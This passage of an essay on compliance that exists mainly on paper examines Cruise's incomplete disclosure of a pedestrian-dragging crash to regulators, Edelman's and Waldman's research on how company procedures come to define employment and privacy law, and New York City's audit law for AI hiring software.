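Before the NHTSA meeting, Cruise's deputy general counsel, Alicia Fenrick, called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly". The team prepared an answer in case someone asked why the car had moved. But Wood, who was playing the video from home, had connection problems. According to at least two participants, he also paused the video at the first impact to take questions and never restarted it. The regulators had not seen the second movement, so they could not ask about it, and none of the six Cruise employees mentioned it.

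The conversation may even have misled the regulators. During discussion of the rescue, someone remarked that the last thing you would want to do is move with a pedestrian underneath, but no one added that the car had done that. Participants disagree about whether Wood or a regulator made the remark first. Afterwards, a Cruise lawyer told a colleague that the video had cut out before the car moved again, and that he expected questions once NHTSA had the file. Cruise staff also marked the prepared question about the movement "[Not discussed]" in their notes.

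Two employees recalled Wood mentioning at the DMV meeting that the car had gone into a "minimal risk condition", the term in California's rules for the low-risk state that a driverless car enters when something goes wrong. A specialist might have understood that the car had tried to pull over, but nobody could have learned from the phrase that a woman was underneath it. The company's chief legal officer, who attended the meeting, says he did not know about the dragging. Two employees told Quinn Emanuel they had heard that a participant was relieved when the DMV did not notice it.

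The plan depended heavily on a good internet connection, and it worked in the afternoon meeting with the city, where the video played properly. An official asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath, and Cruise confirmed that it was. However, two of Cruise's four representatives were watching the full video for the first time, and one compared the moment when the car moved again to a "jolt of lightning".

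Wood presented the video at all four meetings where Cruise showed it, and he had known about the dragging since before dawn. But Quinn Emanuel thought senior lawyers and government affairs staff should have been responsible for disclosing the dragging, because engineers are not trained in what regulators need to know. Those staff relied on Wood to play the video and then waited for questions. According to notes from the preparation for the NHTSA meeting, Wood was supposed to walk the regulators through the video, but he gave only a general overview of the crash. Quinn Emanuel concluded that no one was in charge.

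### The written reports

Cruise had another chance to disclose the dragging in its written reports to NHTSA. The agency requires a report within a day of such a crash and an update after ten days, and it asks for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details" on its form. Cruise left the drafting to a paralegal, who said he had not known about the dragging.

He sent the one-day draft to Fenrick, another lawyer and a communications director. Both lawyers had attended the NHTSA meeting that morning. Among other changes, the reviewers replaced "launching" the pedestrian with "deflecting" her and removed a line about the lack of damage to the car. No one discussed adding the dragging. Some employees later argued that the form covered only the collision itself, which is hard to reconcile with the term "post-crash".

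For the ten-day report, the paralegal asked three colleagues whether there were any updates to the incident, "in particular, any status on the ped". One replied, "Unfortunately no." The colleague meant he had no news of the woman's condition, but the paralegal took the reply as an answer to both parts of the question, checked the incident database and reported to NHTSA that there were no updates. Cruise required a second person to approve the report only if the paralegal decided that something had changed, so there is no evidence that a lawyer read it.

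By then the dragging was public. A local politician had told *Forbes* about it, and the magazine published the story on 6 October. The DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise described the movement in a recall report to NHTSA on 2 November. The next day it included the movement in a crash report for the first time, after GM and the chief legal officer had pressed it to. The lawyer who had expected questions about the video had thought it unnecessary to include the movement in the crash report, because the recall report would describe it.

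### Intent and penalties

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead them. Its best argument is that Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within hours and discussed the dragging openly with the city, which it would have been unlikely to do if it wanted to hide the dragging from the DMV. This does not excuse what Cruise told the press, because its leaders knowingly left out the dragging.

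The authorities took a harsher view of the written reports:

- In June 2024, the Public Utilities Commission imposed its maximum penalty of $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days that Cruise had withheld information, according to Claims Journal (2024).
- In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million under NHTSA's *Consent Order*. The agency asserted that the company had known about the dragging when it filed the one-day and ten-day reports.
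- In November 2024, Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. It admitted giving NHTSA a false record with intent to "impede, obstruct, or influence" the investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

The criminal admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's finding. The law firm was working for Cruise and had described its review as unfinished. But Cruise made the admission in a deal that let it avoid prosecution if it kept to the terms for three years, and companies sometimes accept such deals to end a case. The admission is good evidence that the report was false and that Cruise was responsible, but weaker evidence of what any particular employee was thinking.

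The Public Utilities Commission also declined the city transport agency's request for an independent investigation and relied on the Quinn Emanuel report, according to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian-Dragging Incident* (2024). SFist adds that Cruise paid the injured woman $8 million, almost four times the three penalties combined.

### Thresholds and handovers

OpenAI says its reviewers considered a referral and decided the case did not meet the standard. NHTSA's rules already required Cruise to report its crash, so no one there had to decide whether it was serious enough. The report left out the dragging because many people knew about it and none of them took responsibility for including it.

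The two failures need different remedies. Naming one person to make the final decision would not have helped OpenAI if that person had applied the same narrow test. A company can lower its threshold for contacting the police, but this exposes more innocent people to investigation. A looser standard would not have helped Cruise, which needed somebody responsible for telling regulators about the dragging. Assigning that responsibility would have had almost no downside, so Cruise's failure is harder to excuse.

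Reviewers can also check a threshold more easily than a handover. OpenAI could ask outside experts to judge a sample of the accounts it banned for violence last year but did not refer. Cruise had no equivalent list, because nobody recorded a decision to leave the dragging out of the one-day report. To catch the omission, someone would have had to compare the draft with the engineers' chat messages from that morning. Quinn Emanuel recommended that a regulatory lawyer and either a chief safety officer or a senior engineer approve every crash report. Together, they would know what the car did and what the regulator requires.

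Cruise's ten-day report combined both problems. The company let one person decide whether anything had changed, and he decided without knowing the most important fact. OpenAI promised Canada that it would set up direct contacts with the Canadian police, which should speed up a referral once staff have decided to make one. O'Leary also promised periodic reviews of the thresholds in OpenAI's automated detection system, but that system did flag Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025, and the people who read it decided not to refer it to the police.

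## When compliance exists mainly on paper

Cruise filed the crash reports that federal rules required but left out that its robotaxi had dragged a pedestrian. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied a more routine version of this problem among American employers. They set up the offices, policies and records that a law seemed to call for, and courts gradually came to accept these as proof of compliance.

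### How company procedures come to define the law

In *Working Law* (2016), Edelman argued that racial and sexual inequality persisted at work fifty years after the Civil Rights Act of 1964 because employers had helped to decide what the Act meant. She called this legal endogeneity, because the law's meaning comes partly from inside the organisations it is supposed to control. The law professor Ari Waldman sets out Edelman's account step by step in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020).

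Compliance on paper begins with an ambiguous law. The Act bans discrimination at work but does not define it or tell employers how to prevent it. Personnel managers and lawyers have to interpret the ban, and because their job is to protect the company, they tend to treat it as a risk of being sued. To reduce that risk, they write anti-discrimination policies, appoint diversity officers and create complaint procedures. They also swap ideas with their counterparts at other companies, so companies end up with similar arrangements.

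Disputes then move inside the company. An employee who thinks she was passed over because of her sex complains to a company officer before she sees a lawyer, and the people who designed the procedure decide what counts as discrimination. If she later sues, the company can cite the procedure in its defence. Edelman found that judges at first only mentioned such procedures, then treated them as relevant evidence, and finally accepted their existence as enough.

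The US Supreme Court encouraged this. In 1986 it suggested that a better grievance procedure might have helped an employer accused of sexual harassment. In 1998 it created a formal defence for employers who take reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, if the employee unreasonably fails to use the help available. Judges must still decide whether the employer took reasonable care, but Edelman argues that they often checked only that a procedure existed.

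Suppose two companies have identical complaint procedures and each receives 50 complaints, of which an outside investigator would uphold 20. The first company upholds 18 of them and the second upholds none. A judge who asks only whether there is a procedure will treat them alike. Edelman did not think such procedures were always empty, and the first company's does some good. But a judge has to look at the results to tell whether a company's procedure works.

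### What the lawyers wrote and what the engineers built

Waldman argues that the same thing is happening to privacy law. He interviewed engineers, lawyers, privacy professionals and executives at firms that sell compliance software, and he attended industry conferences and product demonstrations.

The GDPR requires privacy "by design and by default", but Waldman found little official guidance on what engineers should do to comply. The GDPR also requires companies to limit the data they collect, to protect the people the data describe. Industry training often presented this as a way to protect the company from fines. A deputy general counsel told Waldman that many of the "privacy risk" programmes he had seen dealt mainly with risks to the organisation, such as lawsuits and bad publicity. Eleven of the 13 compliance professionals Waldman asked agreed with an executive who said, "we document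 everything so we have a log when someone comes after us."

Waldman's earlier article, *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), examined which privacy protections reached the products. He interviewed nearly 80 technologists in 2016 and 2017, and the article draws on those who had worked for high-tech companies and on 14 lawyers at private firms. Almost all the lawyers thought privacy meant telling users what would happen to their data and letting them choose. Many of the engineers thought it meant security. One engineer said his colleagues believed that "if I encrypt the data, it's private."

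Suppose a recipe app records each user's location every five minutes. The lawyer describes this accurately in the privacy notice, and the engineer encrypts the data so well that nobody can steal them. Both have done their jobs, but neither has asked why a recipe app needs to know where people are. Few users will read the notice, so they are unlikely to ask either.

The companies often had procedures that should have caught such problems. Waldman's interviewees at Google said the privacy team reviewed products near the end of the design process and mostly wanted to know whether anyone could hack them. One remembered a manager saying that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead". Elsewhere, eleven interviewees said their employers had discussed privacy with them only when they joined. Waldman found many of his interviewees through other interviewees, and he warns that they don't represent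 all engineers or lawyers.

Waldman's evidence for the last stage of Edelman's theory, in which the authorities accept the procedures, is mixed. In the best example, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered Google to have an independent assessor check its privacy programme. In the first report, the assessor said that Google had a process for identifying privacy risks and cited Google's own answers as evidence. Waldman had only a redacted copy, so the assessor may have had other evidence. Waldman also counts it as deference when the FTC judges companies by their industry's normal security practices. But in one of his examples, the agency used those practices against a company that had fallen short. He says himself that deference in privacy law is incomplete.

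### The privacy officers who went further

Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan had reached a more hopeful conclusion. For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), they interviewed chief privacy officers whom others in the field had named as leaders. These officers regarded the law as a minimum and spoke of keeping customers' trust and looking after data on customers' behalf. The most successful had direct access to the chief executive and the board.

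Vague law had helped privacy officers because they had to prevent "unfair" practices rather than complete a detailed list of duties, so they had to keep asking what customers expected and what the FTC might object to next. When Bamberger and Mulligan extended their research to Europe for *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), they found that companies in France and Spain, where the rules were more detailed, tended to rely on compliance processes rather than make privacy part of everyday work.

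Vague law can't be the whole explanation, though. A 1994 study of seven American companies found that few gave privacy any attention, and its author blamed the law's ambiguity. The law was still patchy when Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed privacy officers, but by then the FTC had begun to bring privacy cases, states had passed laws requiring companies to disclose data breaches, and campaigners and journalists were watching. The officers said their companies took them seriously for these reasons. Some had their jobs because of an FTC case against their employer.

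Both accounts could be true of the same company, because a privacy officer can write a good policy that never reaches the engineers. But Bamberger and Mulligan told the privacy scholar Daniel Solove that they had also interviewed engineers and others at the same firms for their book. The choice of companies probably matters too, since privacy officers admired by their peers are likely to work for companies that listen to them.

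Enforcement may explain more of the difference. Waldman found that companies that had faced strong regulatory intervention were better at building privacy into design, which fits what the privacy officers said. Google complicates this explanation because it was under an FTC order for much of the period his interviewees described, but that order relied on assessments that could repeat the company's own statements. A vague duty may strengthen privacy officers when a regulator is likely to examine the product, but produce mostly paperwork when the regulator examines only the company's documents. To test this, researchers would have to follow the same duty from the privacy officer's policy to the finished product at companies under both kinds of supervision.

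### New York's law on hiring software

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* offers a test of whether Edelman's theory applies to AI. The law, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks people for jobs and promotions. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists three main duties. An employer must have an independent auditor test the software for bias every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates that it uses the software.

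The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

Suppose 500 men and 400 women apply for a job and the software puts 200 men and 120 women through to interview. The selection rates are 40% for men and 30% for women, so the women's impact ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. If the software gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

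Under a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, a selection method with a ratio below 0.8, or four-fifths, may be discriminatory and deserves investigation. The software in the example would have needed to select eight more women to reach 0.8. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.75 complies with it and may keep using the software, although other discrimination laws still apply.

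The auditor may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This makes statistical sense, because in a group of ten applicants a single decision changes the selection rate by 10 percentage points. However, the smallest minorities, including many Indigenous applicants, may never appear in the results.

### The employer decides whether the law applies

The law covers software only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's 2023 rules, this means the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

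Two employers could therefore use the same software on the same applicants and have different duties. Suppose one gives the software's score 50% of the weight, an interview 30% and the application form 20%. The score counts for more than any other factor, so the employer needs an audit. The other gives the score and the interview 40% each. If it never uses the score to overrule a person's decision, it needs no audit, even though the women's impact ratio is still 0.75.

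An employer might change the weights in its hiring process to give people more say, which would be a good result. It might also change only its description of the process. A rejected applicant can't tell which it did, because she sees neither the weights nor how closely managers follow them.

The law's geographical reach also needs interpreting. According to slides for auditors from New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, an employer whose only office is in the city needs an audit for a fully remote job. If the employer also has offices elsewhere, whether it needs one depends on a "fact specific analysis".

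### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In the autumn of 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that these searches and a later survey of the employers turned up 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York at the time accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices.

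The roughly 95% of employers with no audit report may not all have broken the law, because nobody outside these companies knows how many used software that the law covers. Eighteen reports would be a good result if only 20 employers used such software, but a terrible one if 300 did. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one.

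They list seven possible explanations for a missing audit or notice, which have different legal consequences. The second column of the table assumes that no other exception applies.

| Explanation | Has the employer broken the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no such software | No |
| It has decided that its software falls outside the law | Only if it is wrong |
| It has never heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers its software |
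| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using covered software |
| It has an audit but is withholding the results | Yes, if the law covers its software |
| It sent the notice by email or post | No, as far as the notice is concerned |
| It posted the documents where the students couldn't find them | Possibly, because the audit summary must be conspicuous |

Of the 26 employers that answered the survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and some may well have been right. One employer published an audit but included a long disclaimer arguing that its software was not covered.

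Some employers may have withheld bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. Yet people in the audit industry told Groves and colleagues, in interviews for *Auditing Work* (2024), that many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, fail that rule. Wright and colleagues report that several auditors said clients had paid for an audit of covered software and then declined to publish it.

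The two studies differ less than they appear to. The published audits comprised 13 reports averaging about 30 ratios each, and a single low ratio is enough for a tool to fail the rule. The nine low ratios could therefore have come from as many as nine of the 13 reports. The auditors' accounts of clients who refused to publish are stronger evidence. One employer had also taken down a report with two low ratios before the students began their search.

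Employers have a reason not to publish their ratios. The city can fine them $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, but a published ratio of 0.75 could help a rejected applicant or the federal employment regulator bring a much larger case. A lawyer may reasonably advise a client that the fine is the smaller risk.

This fits only part of Edelman's theory. As she would expect, the law is ambiguous and company lawyers interpret it to reduce risk. But the employers she studied produced many policies and procedures because courts treated them as a defence. New York's employers get no such protection from an audit, and most of those in the study published nothing. A legislature could encourage audits by promising employers that an honest one won't be used against them. That would probably lead to more audits, but if the promise also protected employers who ignored bad results, it would create the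 kind of defence that Edelman criticised.

### What the state found when it checked

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law. It covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCWP had examined 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, as AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics* reports.

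Employers' discretion can't explain this gap, because both teams looked at the same companies. More careful checking would have helped even under the existing rules, but it would not have shown whether companies that had published nothing were using software the rules covered.

DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find such companies. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a compliance company's blog post, reports two complaints in two years and says that only three of the comptroller's staff's 12 test calls to the city's complaint line reached the right place. Better call handling would help, but applicants must still suspect that software rejected them before they can complain. DCWP has since promised to review more companies on its own initiative.

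### The case for paperwork

Wright and colleagues criticise the law but think it may still work, most likely by making employers pause, measure what their software does and discuss whether they need it. One employer told them it no longer used such software for jobs in New York. It is unclear whether that makes hiring there fairer, because employers don't have to publish impact ratios for human recruiters.

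Records can also be useful to people other than those who keep them. The start-up developers who saw little value in technical documentation for the EU's AI Act already knew how their system worked, but an inspector arriving two years later, after half the team had left, would not. In the hiring example, she would need a dated list of applicants with each person's sex, ethnicity, score and result, and the weight managers gave the score. She could then recalculate the ratio of 0.75 and check whether the employer had given the score the 40% weight it claimed. California's SB 53 similarly lets outsiders compare a developer's published safety framework with what the developer does.

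Waldman wants privacy law to move away from checklists and make companies liable for badly designed products, as they are for other defective goods. That would give engineers a reason to care about the design itself. But someone who sues over a design may need the company's records to show what it knew and which alternatives it rejected. The executive who kept a log for "when someone comes after us" meant it for his company's defence, but a plaintiff could also use it to prove her case.

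The most revealing records are often ones nobody wrote for an inspector. Investigators reconstructed what Cruise knew mainly from its staff's messages and database entries rather than its crash reports. An inspector needs access to a company's working records as well as its compliance file, and enough time to compare the two. Otherwise she may have to rely largely on the company's own account, as the assessor who reported on Google did.
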